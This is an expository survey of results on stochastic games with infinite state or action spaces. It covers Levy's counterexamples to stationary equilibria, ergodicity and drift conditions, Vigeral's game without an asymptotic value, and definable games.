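Ashok Maitra and T. Parthasarathy extended Shapley's theorem in 1970. According to Nowak's *Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Borel State Spaces*, they assumed a compact state space and rather strong regularity conditions, which many authors later relaxed. For example, in *Zero-Sum Ergodic Stochastic Games* (2005), Jaśkiewicz and Nowak allow non-compact state spaces and unbounded payoffs. They assume that transitions are weakly continuous, meaning that a small change in the state or the actions only slightly changes the expected value of any bounded continuous function of the next state. Φ then maps continuous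 functions to continuous functions. The value is continuous in the state, and both players have optimal stationary strategies.

Many other papers assume strong continuity, which requires the probability of every set of next states to vary continuously with the actions. Under this assumption, the payoffs and transitions may jump as the state changes. If next year's stock is exactly this year's stock minus the catch, transitions are weakly but not strongly continuous. A slightly larger catch changes next year's stock only slightly, but the probability that next year's stock is exactly 50 tonnes can drop from 1 to 0.

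### Discounted games without a stationary equilibrium

The fixed-point proof for general-sum games requires a compact set of stationary strategies. With countably many states, we can choose a subsequence of strategies that converges in state 1, then a further subsequence that also converges in state 2, and so on. We then take the first strategy from the first subsequence, the second from the second, and so on, to get a sequence that converges in every state.

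If the states are the numbers between 0 and 1, a sequence of strategies may have no subsequence that converges in every state. For example, let the nth strategy play T in state s exactly when the nth binary digit of s is 1. For any subsequence of these strategies, some state has binary digits that alternate between 0 and 1 at the corresponding positions, so the subsequence doesn't converge in that state.

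In 1975, Federgruen and colleagues stated the equilibrium theorem for general state spaces. They inferred that the set of strategies is compact because limits of convergent sequences of strategies are again strategies, but this doesn't guarantee that every sequence has a convergent subsequence. The 1978 published version, *On N-person stochastic games by denumerable state space*, covers only countable state spaces.

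A discounted game that satisfies the 1975 assumptions can lack a stationary Nash equilibrium. Levy (2013) constructs an example in *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium*. Its state is an infinite sequence of +1's and −1's, together with a record of whose turn it is. One player moves at each stage and chooses +1 or −1. Play then either ends or continues with the first entry of the sequence deleted. The payoffs give the player an incentive to match the next player's choice if the first entry is +1 and to do the opposite if it is −1.

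Pure stationary strategies can't satisfy these incentives. Each player's choice would have to equal the first entry times the next player's choice, and therefore the product of the first k entries times the choice made k stages later, for every k. Suppose we draw the entries by independent fair coin tosses. The later choice is then equally likely to be +1 or −1, whatever the first k entries are, so those entries don't help predict the current choice. But if a choice depends measurably on the sequence, we can predict it almost perfectly from enough of the first entries.

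Levy chooses the payoffs so that mixing doesn't help. Two different sequences lead to each next state, and whatever mix the next player uses there, the current player has a strict preference in at least one of them. The players take turns in a cycle long enough that their own next turn hardly matters. Eight players are enough at λ = 1/2, and 58 at λ = 0.1. For small ε, the game has no stationary ε-equilibrium, even after small changes to the payoffs, transitions and discount weight. Equilibria exist if strategies may depend on the whole history.

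Transitions in this game are deterministic. Economists often assume some noise, in the form of absolute continuity, which means that any set of states with probability 0 under one fixed distribution also has probability 0 under every transition. Levy reports that stationary ε-equilibria then exist for every ε > 0. In the same paper he gave a second example, meant to show that exact stationary equilibria may not exist, but Andrew McLennan found a serious error in it. The construction needed a one-round game with certain properties, and McLennan proved that no such game exists.

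Levy and McLennan (2015), in *Corrigendum to "Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium"*, replace the original paper's example with a new one by Levy, which has eight players and no stationary equilibrium for any λ < 1. The states are the numbers from 0 to 1. From state t, play moves to a random point between t and 1 with probability at most 1/16, and otherwise goes to state 1, where all payoffs are 0 forever.

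The proof uses a pair of numbers W(t), the expected payoffs of two of the players, each added up over all states between t and 1. By this definition, W(1) = (0,0). In a stationary equilibrium, the other players' best replies would push W further from (0,0) at almost every t where W is not (0,0). W would then have to be (0,0) throughout, which is impossible because the two players' expected payoffs are never both 0. The other players' payoffs depend on t through a function as erratic as a path of Brownian motion, so that these players are not indifferent.

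*On approximate and weak correlated equilibria in constrained discounted stochastic games* (2022) adds that the example still has no stationary equilibrium if we require one only for a certain random starting state instead of for every starting state.

Under absolute continuity, players can restore exact equilibria with a public signal. Suppose two players both choose their actions by the nth binary digit of the state. As n grows, each player's choices over any interval of states look more like fair coin tosses, but the two players always make the same choice. In the limit, they act as if following one shared coin toss, which independent strategies can't reproduce. *Existence of stationary correlated equilibria with symmetric information for discounted stochastic games* (1992) proves that a stationary equilibrium with public signals exists if payoffs and transition densities are continuous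 in the actions.

Sometimes the state itself provides the signal. *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (He and Sun, 2013) proves that stationary equilibria exist under a condition called coarser transition kernels. Roughly, the state must contain fine detail whose distribution doesn't depend on the previous state and actions once we know the coarser part of the state. In the fishing game, this detail could be the exact temperature, if the fleets can't influence it. The theorem covers several earlier results, including those for games with noise of this kind and for games with finitely many actions in which the transitions don't depend on the current state.

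### Why one recurrent class is not enough

Suppose a random walk on the states 0, 1, 2, … moves up one step with probability p and down one step with probability 1−p, except that at 0 it stays put instead of moving down. If p is strictly between 0 and 1, the walk can get from every state to every other. With finitely many states, this would ensure that the walk keeps returning to each state within a finite average time.

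| p | Average time from state 1 to state 0 | Long-run share of time in state 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 0.333 |
| 0.49 | 50 | 0.039 |
| 0.499 | 500 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | infinite | 0 |
| 0.6 | infinite (never arrives with probability 1/3) | 0 |

At p = 0.5, the walk always returns to 0, but the average time to return is infinite. At p = 0.6, it eventually drifts away and never returns. In both cases, the long-run share of time spent in each state is 0, so there is no stationary distribution.

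The limit proof for finite unichain games used the fact that limits of probability vectors are probability vectors. Here, as p rises to 0.5, the share of time in each state falls to 0, and the limits add up to 0 instead of 1.

The average reward can therefore jump even though the walk never has two separate recurrent classes. Suppose a player chooses between p = 0.6, which gives a reward of 0, and p = 0.4, which gives a reward of 1. Let the nth strategy use 0.6 below state n and 0.4 from state n upward. The walk then stays mostly near state n and spends at least half its time at or above it, so the average reward is at least 1/2 for every n. As n grows, the strategies converge in each state to always using 0.6, which has an average reward of 0.

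### Federgruen's three conditions

Federgruen and colleagues give three conditions, each meant to replace the unichain condition when there are countably many states. They also assume that the action sets are compact, the payoffs are bounded, and both payoffs and transitions are continuous in the actions.

- **Uniform mixing.** There are a number of stages k and a number ρ > 0 such that, under every stationary profile, the distributions of the state k stages after any two starting states overlap by at least ρ. The overlap is the sum over all states of the smaller of the two probabilities.
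- **Bounded return time.** For every stationary profile, there is a state that play reaches within R stages on average from every starting state. The state may depend on the profile, but R may not.
- **Reachability.** Whatever stationary strategies the others use, each player can bring play from any state to any other within R stages on average.

The random walk with p = 0.4 violates all three conditions because it moves only one step at a time and takes 5s stages on average to get from state s to 0. If we add a 1% chance of jumping to 0 at every stage, it satisfies the first condition with k = 1 and ρ = 0.01, and the second with R = 100.

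Each condition bounds the relative discounted values h_λ(s). As in the finite proof, h_λ(s) is a player's discounted equilibrium payoff from state s minus the payoff from a fixed reference state, with the difference divided by λ. Suppose stage payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

Under uniform mixing, every k stages multiply the effect of the starting state by at most 1−ρ. The total effect is at most k(1 + (1−ρ) + (1−ρ)² + …) = k/ρ, which is 100 in the example. With a bounded return time, play from any state reaches one particular state within R stages on average, so the totals from any two starting states differ by at most 2R. Under reachability, a player who starts in a bad state can steer play to a better one and then return to the equilibrium strategy. This deviation can't be profitable, so the bad state is at most R worse than the better one.

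This bound lets us take the limit as λ falls to 0. Because there are countably many states, the equilibrium strategies and all the h_λ(s) converge along some sequence of λ's. In the limit, each player's discounted equation becomes the average-reward equation, with a maximum over that player's own actions.

We also need h to be bounded so that we can take the limit inside the sum over next states. If h were n in state n, a probability of 1/n of moving there would add 1 to the expected h for every n, even though the probability of moving to any fixed state tends to 0. Because h is bounded, the rest of the argument for finite games still works. The limiting strategies are a stationary equilibrium, and each player's average reward is the same from every state.

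The reachability condition can't hold together with the other assumptions if there are infinitely many states, which limits its usefulness. With compact action sets and continuous transitions, play from a given state stays within some finite set for the next 2R stages with probability above 1/2, whatever the players do, so no player can reach the states outside that set within R stages on average. In finite games, the condition reduces to B.2, under which each player can reach every state.

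### Drift conditions

A stable random walk, such as the one with p = 0.4, is a natural model of a queue, so we want a condition that allows it. We can let the bound on h grow with distance from the centre, as long as play tends to return there. To express this, we choose a function V(s) ≥ 1, called a Lyapunov function, that is large in remote states and tends to fall during play.

Suppose the players' actions determine p in each state, but p never exceeds 0.4. Take V(s) = 1.2^s. Above state 0, the expected value of V at the next stage is at most

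(0.4 × 1.2 + 0.6/1.2)V(s) = 0.98V(s),

so V falls by at least 2% per stage on average, whatever the players do. At state 0, it rises to at most 1.08 on average.

In *Denumerable state stochastic games with limiting average payoff*, Borkar and Ghosh (1993) study games with countably many states and compact action sets. Under a Lyapunov condition, they prove that a stationary equilibrium exists for any finite number of players, and that zero-sum games have a value and optimal strategies.

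Jaśkiewicz and Nowak use a drift condition like the one in the example for zero-sum games on general state spaces. It requires V to shrink by a fixed factor on average, with one exception. V need not shrink where there is some minimum probability that the next state is drawn from a fixed distribution, which doesn't depend on the current state or actions. In the example, the exception is state 0, where play stays with probability at least 0.6. Payoffs may be as large as V(s), so in the example they can grow exponentially with the queue's length.

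It follows that the game is geometrically ergodic, meaning that for every pair of stationary strategies, the distribution of the state after n stages approaches a unique stationary distribution, with error at most a constant times V(s)αⁿ for some α < 1. The relative discounted values are then at most a constant times V(s). Jaśkiewicz and Nowak prove that the average value is the same from every state, that both players have optimal stationary strategies, and that the discounted values converge to the average value.

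With uncountably many states, we can't choose a sequence of λ's along which h_λ converges in every state. Instead, we take lower limits of h_λ at and near each state, which gives an inequality in place of the average-reward equation. From this inequality we get a strategy for player 2 that holds player 1 to at most the value. Upper limits give a strategy for player 1 that guarantees at least the value.

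Earlier work on average reward assumed strongly continuous transitions. Nowak (1994), in *Zero-Sum Average Payoff Stochastic Games with General State-Space*, proved that a value and optimal stationary strategies exist under conditions that include several earlier ergodicity assumptions. *Optimal strategies in a class of zero-sum ergodic stochastic games* (1999) also found optimal stationary strategies under geometric ergodicity, and gave a first result on overtaking optimality, a stricter criterion that compares total payoffs over long finite games.

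*Stochastic games with average payoff criterion* (1998) proves that zero-sum games have a value under an ergodicity condition, but it uses additional separability conditions to prove that general-sum games have a stationary Nash equilibrium. The usual limit proof doesn't work in general because it starts from stationary equilibria of the discounted games, and Levy's examples show that these may not exist.

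Hochart (2018), in *An Accretive Operator Approach to Ergodic Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, notes that when there are finitely many states, the ergodicity conditions in this literature all reduce to the irreducible or the unichain condition.

### Finitely many states but infinitely many actions

The limit proof for unichain games still works with infinitely many actions if there are finitely many states, the action sets are compact, and the payoffs and transitions are continuous. Without the unichain condition, even the discounted values may fail to converge as λ falls to 0.

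Vigeral (2013), in *A Zero-Sum Stochastic Game with Compact Action Sets and no Asymptotic Value*, proved that such a game exists by constructing one with four states. Two states are absorbing, with payoffs 1 and −1. The other two, "plus" and "minus", also have payoffs 1 and −1. In plus and minus, both players choose a number between 0 and 1/16. Larger numbers make play more likely to switch between plus and minus, and also more likely to be absorbed. Play is absorbed from plus into the state with payoff 1, and from minus into the state with payoff −1.

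Player 2 wants to leave the state plus. Choosing too small a number keeps play there too long, but choosing too large a number risks a permanent payoff of 1. The best choice for both players is λ. Play then switches states with probability of order √λ and is absorbed with probability of order λ, so it usually switches many times before absorption. The value depends on the ratios between these probabilities in plus and minus.

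Vigeral makes the ratios oscillate forever as the players' numbers approach 0. He first picks the values he wants, then solves Shapley's equations for the transition probabilities. For example, he can make the value equal to sin(ln λ)/16 + √λ from state plus and sin(ln λ)/16 − √λ from state minus. The average of the two is 1/16 at λ ≈ 0.009, −1/16 at λ ≈ 0.0004, and 1/16 again at λ ≈ 0.00002. With slower oscillations, the values of the n-stage games also fail to converge.

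Bewley and Kohlberg's proof doesn't apply to this game because its optimality conditions are no longer a finite list of polynomial inequalities. Players who mix between two actions also have a continuum of choices, but the transition probabilities are then polynomials in the mixing probabilities, so they can't oscillate infinitely often.

Vigeral compares his game with a finite one in which each player can only "stay" or "quit". Play switches between the states plus and minus if exactly one player quits. If both quit, play is absorbed with probability p₊ from plus or p₋ from minus, and otherwise stays in the same state. As λ falls to 0, the discounted values converge to (√p₊ − √p₋)/(√p₊ + √p₋). His infinite game behaves as if p₊ and p₋ kept changing with λ.

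Renault presents a simpler example, a variant of one by Bruno Ziliotto, in which only one player moves in each state. In state 0, the payoff is 0 and player 1 chooses a number α. Play moves to state 1 with probability α, moves to an absorbing state with payoff 0 with probability α², and otherwise stays in state 0. In state 1, the payoff is 1 and player 2 chooses a number β between 0 and 1/2. Play moves to state 0 with probability β and to an absorbing state with payoff 1 with probability β².

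If player 1 chooses α = c√λ and player 2 replies optimally, the discounted payoff tends to 2c/(1+c)² as λ falls to 0. This limit is largest at c = 1, where it is 1/2. Now suppose player 1 can choose only 0, 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on. When λ is 1/256, 1/4,096 and so on, √λ is one of the available numbers, and the values tend to 1/2. When λ is 1/1,024, 1/16,384 and so on, the nearest available numbers are half and twice √λ, and the values tend to 4/9.

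The transition probabilities here are polynomials. The oscillation comes from the gaps in player 1's action set, which occur arbitrarily close to 0.

### Definable games

*Definable Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Bolte, Gaubert and Vigeral, 2015) rules out such oscillations by restricting the sets and functions that describe the game. It uses o-minimal structures, which generalise the semialgebraic sets in Bewley and Kohlberg's proof. An o-minimal structure is a collection of sets that contains all solution sets of polynomial equations. Combining its sets, taking complements or dropping coordinates always gives another set in the collection. On the real line, it contains only finite unions of intervals and points. We call its members definable, and a function is definable if its graph is.

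The last requirement excludes player 1's action set in Renault's example, which consists of infinitely many separate points, and the function sin(ln λ) near 0, which equals 0 at infinitely many separate points. Some structures contain the exponential function and the logarithm, so definable games can use many functions besides polynomials.

A definable function of one variable changes direction only finitely many times. If a game's Shapley operator is definable, its discounted values are definable functions of λ, so they are monotone for λ close enough to 0. Since they are also bounded, they converge as λ goes to 0. Their total variation near 0 is also finite, so Mertens and Neyman's strategies work and the game has a uniform value.

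Bolte and colleagues prove that the Shapley operator is definable if the payoffs and transition probabilities are definable and separable. A function is separable if it is a finite sum of terms, each the product of a function of player 1's action and a function of player 2's. By approximating the payoffs, they also show that a uniform value exists when the transitions are definable and separable but the payoffs are only continuous. Their result covers games with polynomial transitions, definable games in which one player has finitely many actions, and games with definable transitions in which only one player moves in each state.

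"Definable Zero-Sum Stochastic Games" leaves open whether every definable game has a definable Shapley operator, possibly in a larger structure. It shows that a larger structure can be necessary by giving a game with semialgebraic payoffs and transitions whose Shapley operator isn't semialgebraic.
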